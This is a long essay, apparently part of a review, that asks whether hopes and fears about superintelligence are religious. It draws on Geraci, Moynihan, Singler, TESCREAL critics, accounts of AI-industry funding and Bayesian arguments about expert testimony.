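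Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has written a book on how people came to think about human extinction, makes a similar distinction in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He argues that an apocalypse finally fulfils the moral order of the universe, while extinction ends that order and leaves a physical universe with nobody to value anything. He considers extinction a distinctly modern idea.

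Many people who fear superintelligence also describe an alternative in which humans keep control and the machines help cure disease and end poverty. *The AI Apocalypse*, a 2026 Social Science Research Council essay by Ruby Thelot, compares the fear of superintelligence with Gog and Magog, the enemies whose arrival leads to messianic redemption in Jewish thought. The comparison fits writers who see the danger as a trial that leads to paradise, but not those who expect only death.

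Readers of an apocalypse also cannot change its outcome, because God has already settled it, whereas most people who warn about AI think that research or laws could still prevent a disaster. In that respect they are closer to the biblical prophets. Jonah, for example, told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, but they repented and God spared it.

| | Ancient apocalypses | Texts of hope | Texts of doom |
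|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil rules the world | Bodies are weak and mortal | People are building machines they can't control |
| What brings the change | God | Evolution and technology | The machines |
| Is the outcome certain? | Yes | Moravec and Kurzweil say yes | Usually no |
| What follows | A purified world | Immortal minds in a computed world | Extinction, or a good future if humans keep control |
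| Who judges people | God | Nobody | Nobody |

Both hopeful and fearful writers about the singularity expect a power far above the human level, think it may come soon, and urge their readers to act. One contributor to the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced argues that both outlooks are rooted in anxiety, with the hopeful anxious about present suffering and death and the fearful about what machines may add to them.

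Both usually lack three things that most people would expect of a religion: worship, regular ritual and a moral law that decides who is saved. There are exceptions, and The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* recounts that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered a church for the worship of an AI "Godhead". In Revelation, God judges the dead by what they have done, but Kurzweil doesn't require anyone to behave well before uploading, and a machine that is indifferent to humans would kill people regardless of how they had behaved.

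The best-known exception is a 2010 post by a user called Roko on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality. He argued that a future superintelligence, built to do as much good as possible, might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. It could even punish the dead by simulating them. His argument has a judge, a duty and the threat of eternal torment, and forum users compared it to Pascal's wager, which holds that it is prudent to believe in God because so much is at stake. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned further discussion. He wrote that the post had psychologically harmed some readers and that he hoped its argument was false. A notorious post that the forum's founder suppressed is weak evidence of what people who fear AI generally believe.

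### Which definition of religion?

Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, looks at the wider movement behind the hopeful texts. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, thirty years after he published *Religion without Revelation*. Tirosh-Samuelson considers the aims of transhumanists who want longer and healthier lives plainly secular, but she finds the writing of those who hope for immortality in cyberspace full of religious themes.

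She begins with features that scholars commonly find in world religions, including supernatural beings, a sense of the sacred, ritual, a moral code, prayer, and a comprehensive worldview that a community lives by. She then lists what transhumanism shares with traditional religions: the pursuit of perfection, the wish to end poverty, sickness and suffering, the belief that the future will be better than the past, and a concern with transcendence. The two lists hardly overlap, and most of the second could also describe a public-health charity, which would have almost none of the features in the first.

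Tirosh-Samuelson acknowledges the main difference, that believers turn to prayer, ritual, meditation and moral discipline where transhumanists turn to technology. She quotes another scholar's suggestion that transhumanism is "religious, if not a religion", which seems about right. Her later conclusion that it functions as a religion "by all measures" is too strong, since she also says that its rituals have yet to develop.

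Geraci uses a broader definition from the historian David Chidester, who describes religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism clearly meets this definition, but so do superhero comics and much writing about animal rights. We learn less about a movement by showing that it meets a broad definition than a narrow one. A critic who calls the singularity a religion in this sense and then attacks it for irrational worship has changed definitions.

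Geraci doesn't use the word as an insult. He credits Moravec and Kurzweil with "intellectual honesty" about their spiritual claims. He notes that Kurzweil himself has spoken of a "spiritual quest" and of the need for a new religion, so readers don't have to infer the religious element.

### Did the ideas come from religion?

Two sets of ideas can have the same structure without the same origin, just as bats and birds both have wings but did not inherit them from a common winged ancestor. Showing that singularity writers took their ideas from religion requires evidence of how those ideas reached the writers.

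Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, called on humanity to use science to raise the dead. According to Tirosh-Samuelson, he inspired leading Russian space scientists, and the Russian Transhumanist Association, founded in 2003, adopted his view. She thinks Kurzweil may not have known Fedorov's theology in any detail, yet he came to a similar hope. Both men may have drawn on the doctrine of resurrection, which Judaism and Christianity share, or each may simply not have accepted that the dead were gone. Gregory Jordan, a transhumanist whom she quotes, prefers the second kind of explanation, attributing the similarities to ambitions and longings that all humans have.

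Moynihan traces arguments about superintelligence further back, to late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham, who worried about what an all-powerful God might do. They distinguished the way God has chosen to act from the far wider range of ways God could act. Moynihan sees a resemblance to the distinction between an "aligned" AI, which acts in keeping with human interests, and an unaligned one. The likeness is only partial, because the theologians were asking what God was free to do, while AI researchers are asking how to build a machine that does what people want.

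He also finds an old linguistic link between perfection and extinction. In Greek, the words for "perfect", "end" and "die" are related, and he cites Sanskrit *nirvana* and Arabic *fana* as further examples. He calls the pattern Indo-European, although Arabic is not an Indo-European language. If Arabic speakers made the link independently, the idea arose more than once, and its appearance in writing about AI would be weaker evidence that such writing descends from Christianity.

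Moynihan draws on an older dispute to explain what such a history can prove. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was only a disguised form of the Christian hope for the end of history, and was therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people had begun to believe in progress because the end kept failing to arrive while their own discoveries accumulated. In his view, Christianity had taught them to expect an answer about where history was going, and they then extended the modest idea of progress until it seemed to provide one.

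Moynihan sides with Blumenberg and applies the lesson to AI. He thinks the fear of human extinction is reasonable and the risks from AI are real, but he distrusts the hope that a well-designed superintelligence will find one perfect answer to every question of value and fix it for ever. He suspects that people who hope for this want AI to keep a promise that religion made. He admits that he may have made this kind of mistake at the end of his own book.

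Moynihan therefore refuses to use the history against AI safety. Everyone's ideas carry traces of theology, including those of the critics who claim to expose a secular religion. He sees the history as a reason to watch for distortions in how people describe the danger, but not as evidence that there is no danger.

### Japan and India

Geraci finds a different pattern in Japan, where hopes of uploading are not common. This is rough evidence that the fear of death alone does not produce them. In Shinto, the spiritual power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories installed their early robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some Japanese prayed to a golden automaton that looked like a Buddhist sculpture. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he denied that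 anyone could be sure a robot would become conscious.

In these examples the robot joins the world as it is, and nobody expects to escape the body. Geraci concludes that a society's religious background affects how people receive technology. His evidence supports this only partly, because his Japanese cases concern robots in factories and ceremonies, while Moravec and Kurzweil were writing about the future of the universe. A like-for-like comparison would need Japanese writing on superintelligence.

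In 2010, Geraci wrote that "we have no idea" how India's religious traditions might affect robotics. His 2018 conference summary, published in CenSAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypse*, describes a "functional absence" of apocalyptic ideas about AI in India in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries. Since Indians also fear death, this counts against the view that fear of death alone produces such ideas. But Geraci adds that they have begun to spread there along with science fiction and the internet. An Indian student can evidently pick them up without a Christian upbringing, so people who hold these ideas today may not have a Christian background, even if the ideas have Christian roots.

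Three countries are too few to separate religion from other causes. The United States differs from India in its Christian history, but it also has Hollywood and most of the leading AI companies. A better test would add largely Christian countries with little AI industry, such as the Philippines, and countries with a large AI industry but few Christians, such as China. If singularity writing were popular in China and rare in the Philippines, the industry would look like the more important cause.

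### What close reading leaves out

How religious singularity writing appears depends partly on which texts a scholar chooses. Geraci's principal modern texts are four books by Moravec and Kurzweil. Michael DeLashmutt, a theologian who finds an implied "techno-theology" in such writing, also relies on Moravec and Kurzweil, and adds the physicist Frank Tipler. Their agreement shows that the religious themes in these books were not imagined by a single reader, but it is weak evidence about other authors. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, published a special report on the singularity. By Geraci's account, most of its contributors accepted that a machine could in principle equal the brain, but thought this was centuries away at the earliest, so a scholar who started with their articles would have found very little apocalyptic thinking.

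The same problem arises within a book, where a few striking sentences about immortality can outweigh hundreds of pages about computer chips. A fairer method would be to draw passages at random, include other optimistic texts as a control, such as ones on cancer research or space travel, and give them all to readers who don't know what the scholar hopes to find. Bareis and colleagues used a common coding sheet to look for undefended assumptions in papers on existential risk, so a similar sheet should be possible for religious themes.

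A framework can also make a scholar overlook things. In the symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali argues that Geraci's analysis misses the history and politics of race and colonialism. A reader looking for three elements of ancient apocalypticism is unlikely to notice, for instance, whose future an author means by "humanity".

Close reading can establish what an author claims, how the claims fit together and which older ideas they resemble, but not what readers believe. Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, partly through the website robots.net, and found that 30% had read at least one book of this kind. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually interested in the subject, and they can read a book without accepting its ideas. Doctorow and Stross, for example, know these ideas well enough to write novels about them, but look for what could go wrong.

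Geraci's 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* draws on interviews with roboticists and AI researchers as well as on texts. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Many of the older staff had read Moravec's *Mind Children*, but Geraci could learn what they thought of it only by asking them.

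## Communities, money and media behind hope and alarm

Anthropologists, sociologists and journalists have tried to find out who expects superintelligence, how those people came to expect it, and who pays for their work, by attending conferences, reading forums and following donations. Most of their studies are small, but together they describe a network of people with its own donors, careers and quarrels.

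### From the Extropians to the laboratories

The Extropians were transhumanists, many of them in California, who hoped that technology would abolish ageing and wanted governments not to interfere. The philosopher Max More co-founded their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both posted on the group's mailing list in the 1990s, long before either was well known.

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with money from two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to make superintelligence arrive sooner. Yudkowsky then came to fear what such a machine might do. By 2005 the institute still believed superintelligence was coming, but was working on how to keep it from harming people.

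Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became one of the institute's main donors and helped pay for its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. He met Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, through the 2010 Summit and became an early investor in their company. Kurzweil had meanwhile co-founded Singularity University, which grants no degrees and mainly teaches short courses to executives and entrepreneurs. In 2012 Singularity University took over the institute's name and the Summit, and the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

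Yudkowsky's forum, LessWrong, opened in 2009 and became the main meeting place of the "rationalists", who want to reason better and, in many cases, stop AI from destroying humanity. Many of them also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that looks for how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. According to Farrell's *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), rationalist ideas explain why Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit, so that it would confront the dangers of machine intelligence. Some of its staff later feared that it was putting the opportunities ahead of the dangers, and left to found Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who had also donated to MIRI, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

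This history explains how a few founders and donors came to take superintelligence seriously. It explains much less about the thousands of engineers who joined their companies later, many of whom may have wanted interesting work and a good salary. The people in this history also do not all agree. Thiel helped fund both a laboratory trying to build AGI and an institute that feared it.

The sociologist Cecilia Calheiros has studied a different source of such hopes, the meeting of Californian counterculture and cybernetics, the science of feedback in machines and living things. Some people in that circle expected the internet to link its users spiritually as well as technically and so produce a collective mind. Vinge's large network that "wakes up" together with its users closely resembles this idea. Calheiros analysed what people wrote and said, so her work shows that the hope circulated among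 technologists, but not how many held it.

### How newcomers join

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, follows an imaginary computer science student whose path they consider close to one that many real people take. She worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build, joins a student society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the online forums. Discussions there about how to do the most good persuade her to work on the risks of AI, so she takes a job at a company that builds language models. She later realises that the community that shaped these decisions is also influencing governments and the press.

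They call the people on this path an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Four activities hold it together: forums and career advice, forecasts, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. These could reinforce one another. A forecast of AGI within ten years makes safety research look urgent, a prize draws new people into the research, and a career adviser can point to a growing field. The notes for the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe the community as propped up by a spiral of urgency that the community itself reproduces.

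Money speeds this up. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, committed large sums to effective altruism and related causes through the FTX Future Fund, which paid for organisations, research and media projects that carried the community's ideas to a wider public. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the same year and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving, which suggests it did not depend entirely on his money.

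Much of this description would also fit cancer research or climate science, which have student societies, prizes, career advice and wealthy donors. Showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require comparing it with other fields, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately study only one. They mention the rival "AI ethics" community, which focuses on AI's present harms, but don't examine it in the same way.

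Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests what a more closed field might lose. Researchers worried about existential risk built their own institutions outside the universities. They escaped some of academia's burdens but perhaps also gave up some of its strengths, such as anonymous review by strangers. Still, the community does sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions about itself. 80,000 Hours, which steers people into careers such as AI safety, judged the forecasts of AGI unreliable.

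### Two days at a conference, and a forum

The anthropologist Beth Singler's example of hope was a two-day transhumanist conference she attended in Britain, organised by a philosophical society that undergraduates had founded. Between 50 and 60 people came on the busier day, most of them young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering. Singler counted about four men for every woman. They met in an oak-panelled university room hung with portraits of illustrious men, and drank tea from a kettle on the floor.

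The organisers grouped the audience by how much each person already knew about the society's aims, and gave every group a guide to explain them at its level. Singler joined the beginners. The society wanted to find, by reason alone, a rule that would decide all other ethical questions. When she remarked that this ultimate good sounded rather like a god, the others strongly denied it.

One speaker argued that humanity has a duty to phase out suffering by redesigning its biology, and told the young academics in the room not to spend all their time writing for journals. Somebody raised *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower classes content with a drug. The speaker answered that happier people would be more active and harder to dominate. The audience was evidently free to object, which doesn't fit the image of a congregation receiving revealed truth.

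Singler's example of despair was LessWrong, where she read discussions without taking part. A survey of its users in 2016 found an average age of 28. Of those who gave their sex at birth as male or female, 84% were male. Most answered that they had no religious views (84.2%), while 29.9% came from families without religious beliefs or affiliations. If the same people answered both questions, at least 54% were unbelievers from families with some religious connection:

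84.2 − 29.9 = 54.3

This could be because people who lose their faith look for a substitute in superintelligence, or because a forum about rationality attracts people who have already argued themselves out of one set of beliefs. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare these users with others of the same age, country and education who don't expect superintelligence.

Some of the forum's users themselves said that Roko's argument about a punishing superintelligence reminded them of what they had heard at Sunday school. Others suspected a trick to raise money for AI research. Singler also saw a likeness to tithing in effective altruism, whose followers can pledge to give at least a tenth of their income for as long as they work. They promise to give to whichever organisations do the most good, so they can keep the pledge by funding mosquito nets, without giving anything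 to AI causes.

Fear sometimes influenced private decisions. In 2018 a Twitter user who took Roko's scenario seriously wrote that they would rather not have children than expose them to such a machine. But fear and jokes are hard to tell apart online. That October, Boston Dynamics released a promotional video showing its humanoid robot keeping its balance as it leapt over obstacles. People replied with references to Skynet, the computer network that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, and one wondered how long the robot could chase you before its battery ran out.

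Singler selected one gathering to illustrate hope and one forum to illustrate despair, so her work can't show which mood is more common. She also kept the conference anonymous, which protects its speakers but prevents anyone from checking her account. She adds evidence about behaviour to Geraci's comparison of texts. Both the hopeful and the fearful wanted people to act, whether by funding research, changing careers or redesigning the human body.

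### Churches, prayers and a running joke

A few people say they worship AI. Levandowski, who made his fortune in self-driving cars, founded his church, Way of the Future, in 2015. He closed it in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, a little over $172,000, to a civil rights organisation. According to The MIT Press Reader, he announced a new version in November 2023 and claimed that a "couple thousand people" were joining him, though there appears to be no independent count.

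Even Levandowski, who wants to worship a machine that people will build, used the word "god" in a limited sense. He explained in 2017 that he meant something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, and asked what else one would call it. He did not mean a god who makes lightning or causes hurricanes. Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, is closer to traditional religion. He already believes in God and expects technology to carry out part of God's plan. He regards the Christian resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity as the same event.

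Using AI in worship is a separate practice. In 2023 ChatGPT led a service for a Lutheran congregation in Germany through an on-screen avatar. A temple in Malaysia has installed an AI version of the sea goddess Mazu, and a Swiss church has tried an AI Jesus that gives advice. The people who use these systems may think of them as talking prayer books. In *Prompts and Prayers*, Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026) nevertheless see a new outlook growing that they call "GPTheology", in which people treat ChatGPT and similar systems as semi-divine oracles.

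Their evidence comes from six communities on the discussion site Reddit, including r/singularity, r/Futurology and r/Christianity. They proceeded as follows:

1. They searched for phrases in four categories: AI as god, AI as saviour, AI prophecies, and AI prayer or ritual.
2. They took the 30 highest-ranked posts on each theme from the relevant communities, with up to ten comments on each post. After removing duplicates and damaged records they had 2,051 texts.
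3. A language model, Llama 3 8B, picked out the "religious or spiritual points", 7,857 in all.
4. A program repeatedly merged the most similar points, with the model writing a summary of each merged pair. This produced 29 tree-shaped groups, and the researchers labelled the main ones with elements of religion, such as miracles, evil, prophets and life after death.

The groups included fears of an AI Antichrist, hopes of uploading one's mind to escape death, and descriptions of chatbots as oracles. Some users had fed old conversations with dead relatives into an AI system and called it a blessing to "talk" to them again. Others wrote about AI as an ordinary human product and wanted people not to worship or demonise it.

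The study shows that people on Reddit say such things, but it can't show that a new religion is growing. Anyone who searches for "AI god" and "worship AI" will find religious language. Cheres and colleagues say that users' religious vocabulary confirms that the researchers did not impose the framework, but they chose many of the posts by searching for that vocabulary. Other search phrases, such as "daily prompts" and "I ask AI for life advice", have no religious meaning unless one already assumes that a prompt resembles a prayer. The researchers also asked the model to look for religious points, and it found almost four per text, which suggests that it was not very strict.

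Jokes also make posts about AI hard to interpret. One user claimed to be polite to chatbots so that they would spare him when the revolution came. Another offered to serve "the AI Goddess, even if it means death". Cheres and colleagues acknowledge the irony in such remarks but still treat them as signs of reverence. A better test would be to draw posts about AI at random, have two people code each one independently, and record whether the writer was serious, joking or mocking somebody else. Unlike their method, this would also yield a percentage.

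AI researchers in San Francisco joke that they are "building God". According to a 2026 article in The Free Press, nobody its writer has met means this literally. The phrase refers to an AI that might know or be able to do almost anything after it starts to improve itself, and it distinguishes that prospect from inventions like social media. The writer describes AI workers as mostly lapsed or never religious, and too absorbed in their work to be looking for a substitute faith.

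This is one person's impression of the people they happened to meet, and a joke can express a hope that the person telling it would not seriously defend. Still, it should make outsiders careful about how they interpret such language. A researcher who says at a party that he is building God means something very different from an engineer who files papers for a church, even though their words are similar. To learn which attitude prevails in a laboratory, someone could privately ask its employees what they think a superintelligence would be unable to do.

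### A schism among engineers

In December 2023 the political scientist Farrell described the dispute over AI as a split between two sects: accelerationists, who worship progress and want AI to advance as fast as possible, and "doomers", who fear that a godlike machine will destroy us. Farrell traces both to Vinge's 1993 essay, and says that Kurzweil developed its hopeful side and Yudkowsky its fearful one.

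The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023, and Farrell counted the words "we believe" in it 113 times. Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths and so amount to murder. He also drew up a list of "patron saints". The first was Based Beff Jezos, the online persona of a former Google engineer who claimed to have founded "effective accelerationism" and called it a "meta-religion". A few months before the manifesto, Andreessen had dismissed people who worried about AI risk as a cult.

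Farrell compares this with the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon, who two centuries ago proposed a religion of progress under a 21-member "Council of Newton". The musician Grimes suggested a similar council for AI, made up of company heads and others who understand the technology. Farrell thinks engineers can disagree about whether AI will save or kill us and still agree that they should be the ones to decide.

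The word "schism" explains why the two sides argue so bitterly. They share a vocabulary, a set of books and often a circle of friends, and each thinks the other has betrayed a common cause. The word explains less about the role of money. Andreessen invests in technology companies and stands to lose from strict regulation, so he would have had a commercial reason to write his manifesto even if he had never read Vinge.

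Farrell's two sects are also too few to cover the range of views. Readers of his article complained that he had invented factions and reduced arguments to labels, and that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction was irrelevant to the quality of his reasoning. A larger sample supports the complaint about factions. *AI discourse analyzed* collected some 400,000 tweets written after 1 March 2023 by about 740 influential accounts. An AI system summarised each person's views, and grouping the summaries produced five main clusters. One consisted of people with a high P(doom), but another was a "pragmatic safety establishment" that fits neither of Farrell's sects.

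Finding five groups is weak evidence that the field has exactly five, because an analyst can usually get more or fewer by changing the settings, and influential Twitter users are an unusual set of people. But if most of the field belonged to one of two camps, a method like this should have found two large groups.

### The TESCREAL dispute

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think people who hope for superintelligence and people who fear it belong to one movement. In 2023 they named it TESCREAL, after the initials of seven sets of ideas: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope that humanity will spread through space and transform the universe. Longtermists believe that improving the very long-term future is a leading moral priority.

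*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, offers the theory as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal of AI research. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies share founders and ideals that go back to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They also say that the threat of extinction and the promise of utopia can both justify spending almost any amount on AGI while people ignore the harm that AI does to minorities and the environment.

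Some of the historical links are real. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was later president of the British Eugenics Society, and the overlap among Extropians, rationalists and early donors to AI safety is well documented. But people can use a word without sharing the politics of the man who coined it. Hughes (2012), a transhumanist, starts his history with the first hominids capable of abstract thought, who he thinks already imagined radically better lives. If he is right, the wish to improve human beings is far older than eugenics, and eugenicists were only some of the people who acted on it.

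In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan, who writes for a magazine connected with effective altruism, asks whether the label is informative at all. She objects that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single block and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist, although he was supposedly great friends with them. Others have pointed to effective altruists who just want to help the poor and are astonished to hear that they belong to a eugenic conspiracy. The philosopher Seth Lazar called Gebru and Torres's account highly polemical, and Torres replied that this depends on the reader.

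Gebru and Torres make a stronger case that the people they call "TESCREALists" are connected than that they share a doctrine. They can show that many of these people read the same authors and took money from the same donors. But the label covers both Andreessen, who compares slowing AI to murder, and Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI, so it doesn't help us predict how someone would vote on a law about AI. A survey could measure how strongly the seven beliefs are correlated. It would be wrong to call them a "bundle" if people who accept longtermism were no more likely than their colleagues to want brain implants or to want humans to settle the galaxy.

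### Promises that attract money

Sociologists who study expectations in technology have described a cycle that offers a simpler explanation, without religion or shared philosophy. Engineers promise something, and the promise attracts investors, public money and students. The added people and money produce some progress, and the size of the effort makes the promise more believable. Rivals then feel they have to join. Eventually, a company may invest in AGI mainly because other companies are doing so.

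In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in December 2025, James O’Sullivan of University College Cork argues that the leaders of AI companies present superintelligence as inevitable and dangerous, and themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it. He says this makes their companies look indispensable, excuses the lack of steady profits and makes slowing down seem reckless. He points to Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, which was worth $500 billion by some estimates when he wrote.

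O'Sullivan thinks the language used about AI helps sustain both hope and alarm. "We can't stop progress" presents a decision by particular people as a law of nature. "Alignment" presupposes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty of controlling it is technical. Journalists contribute when they report each new model as a step towards AGI, often relying on the company that made it. Companies can get headlines for free with claims such as Altman's announcement in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived.

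Universities can join the cycle too. O'Sullivan says that they set up AI safety centres to attract industry money, and that young researchers follow the grants. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, accuses institutes sympathetic to the industry of helping it spread speculation about AI. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, quoted in Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, suspect that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their mainstream publications. These claims are plausible, but none of these writers measures how much difference the money makes. One could compare the same researchers' predictions before and after they accepted a grant.

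Some of O'Sullivan's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He says that human-level AI has always been a couple of decades away, near enough to attract investment and far enough off to avoid accountability. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected date has moved closer every time. He also says that talk of superintelligence brings companies minimal regulation, yet complains that governments have written some of their most forceful rules for the most powerful models. One of his examples is an American executive order that required large developers to share technical information with the government. Alarm had helped to create that burden, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared.

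The cycle also leaves open whether the promise is true. For decades, chip makers treated the expected doubling of capacity as a timetable and invested to keep up with it. The forecast came true partly because people believed it, but the gains in speed were real. O'Sullivan is right that investment in AGI steers talent and money away from other kinds of AI, but that investment may still produce AGI.

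Interests alone can't explain where the belief came from, either. Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965 and Vinge about the end of the human era in 1993, when neither had an AI company to promote. The Singularity Institute had no product to sell when it turned to alarm in 2005, though it needed donations. Commercial interest explains much better why parliaments now hear a view that a few hundred people once discussed on mailing lists.

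### Alarm at a price

If alarm were only a way of selling AI, people would drop it when it began to cost them money. O'Sullivan sees this happening in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and he returned within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. O'Sullivan concludes that the alarm was always about profit rather than saving humanity.

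The episode shows that investors and staff could overrule a board whose legal duty was to the company's mission, but it is poor evidence of what anyone sincerely believed. The directors acted against a popular chief executive and suffered for it, but by O'Sullivan's own account they were worried about honesty rather than extinction. An employee who wanted Altman back might have been protecting his shares, or might have thought that if OpenAI collapsed, someone less careful would take the lead.

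Resignations are a better test. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He was 75 and already famous, so he risked little. Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take vested shares away from former employees.

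Kokotajlo's decision is hard to explain as marketing for OpenAI, and his sacrifice is good evidence that he believed what he said. Most people don't risk their savings on a view they hold only for effect. A sceptic could answer that he gained a reputation, and that the community Ahmed and colleagues describe has jobs and grants for people who leave a laboratory in protest. He now leads the AI Futures Project, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign. His sacrifice doesn't show that he was right about AI, since people have given up more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

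Employees who speak out and stay are harder to interpret. In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Hubinger was still working at Anthropic in September when he gave his high estimate of the risk of extinction. A warning from inside a company can annoy its managers and invite regulation, but it can also advertise the product's power and its makers' honesty. An employee risks less by calling for an industry-wide slowdown than by calling for one at their own company alone, because a general slowdown may leave their employer in the lead.

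Alarm also comes from people who have no obvious stake. The three Nordic mathematics professors who gave such high estimates of the risk in November 2026 were not selling AI, and most of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys don't run companies. They may still have absorbed their opinions from a press that relies on AI companies. But a theory that attributes chief executives' alarm to profit needs an extra step like this to explain the professors' alarm.

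Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, told *The New York Times* in April 2024 that the rhetoric of AGI was about creating God, and that as a strong atheist he didn't believe in it. He was more concerned about American AI companies' influence on other cultures. Mensch knows how these systems work, and his remark shows that someone can build large language models without expecting a superintelligence. He also competes with OpenAI and Anthropic on a much smaller budget, and both of his views, if correct, give European customers a reason to buy from Mistral.

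## Whether religious fervour counts against the prediction

Calling a belief religious can mean that its believers behave like a religious group, that they believe it out of hope or fear rather than because of evidence, or that it is false. Critics of superintelligence often shift between these charges. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, writes that he has lived for over a decade in the San Francisco Bay Area among a "millenarian death cult" that warns of a machine god. "Cult" describes how people behave, but many readers will also take it to mean that no such machine is coming.

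### Behaviour, motives and truth

Conferences, pledges and shared books are evidence of how believers in superintelligence behave. Anyone who concludes from them that superintelligence won't arrive commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for or against the ring structure, which experiments later confirmed.

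A charge about motives establishes more, if it is true. Suppose a man expects superintelligence only because he is terrified of dying and hopes that machines will save him. He would expect it whatever the evidence was, so his belief gives nobody else a reason to share it, and he ought to reconsider it. He could still be right, because whether superintelligence arrives doesn't depend on why he expects it.

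Horgan (2025) makes a charge of this kind in *The Singularity Cult*. He thinks Altman and other technology billionaires want money and power, and then longer lives in which to enjoy them. This charge fits people who hope to live for ever more than it fits people who expect machines to kill them, although fear can distort judgment too.

A critic may answer that the history of failed prophecy is evidence against the prediction. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes a long series of predicted technological catastrophes, including nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, and looks for a common social cause, but adds that people should evaluate the reasoning behind each prediction separately from the trend. The series is a fair reason to start with a low estimate of doom, though a weaker one than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction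 of extinction. It gives little reason to doubt that superintelligence will exist, since most of the earlier predictions were about bombs, food or fuel.

### What fervour does to testimony

Fervour matters most to people who can't check the evidence themselves and have to rely on experts. Bayes' rule tells them how far to change their minds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the experts would be to give their testimony if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose Maria's credence in superintelligence by some date is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). If the ratio is 4, the testimony raises her odds to 1 and her credence to 50%. She then learns that many of the experts are fervent believers who might have given the same testimony even if the claim were false. If this cuts the ratio to 1.5, her odds are 0.375 and her credence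 is about 27%. If it makes the testimony worthless, the ratio is 1 and her credence returns to 20%.

The experts' fervour gives her no reason to go below 20%. It would do so only if the ratio were less than 1, meaning that experts would be more likely to preach about superintelligence if it were not coming than if it were. This is hard to believe, because we should also expect fervour when a danger is real. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, the people who knew about it would raise money, abandon their careers and talk of little else.

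Testimony from a close-knit group can also be weaker evidence even if nobody in it is fervent. Three independent experts, each with a ratio of 4, would multiply Maria's odds by 64 and raise her probability to 94%. If two of them were only repeating what the other had told them, the combined ratio would still be 4, and her probability should rise only to 50%. She should therefore give less weight to a hundred people who read the same forum than to a hundred who reached the same view separately.

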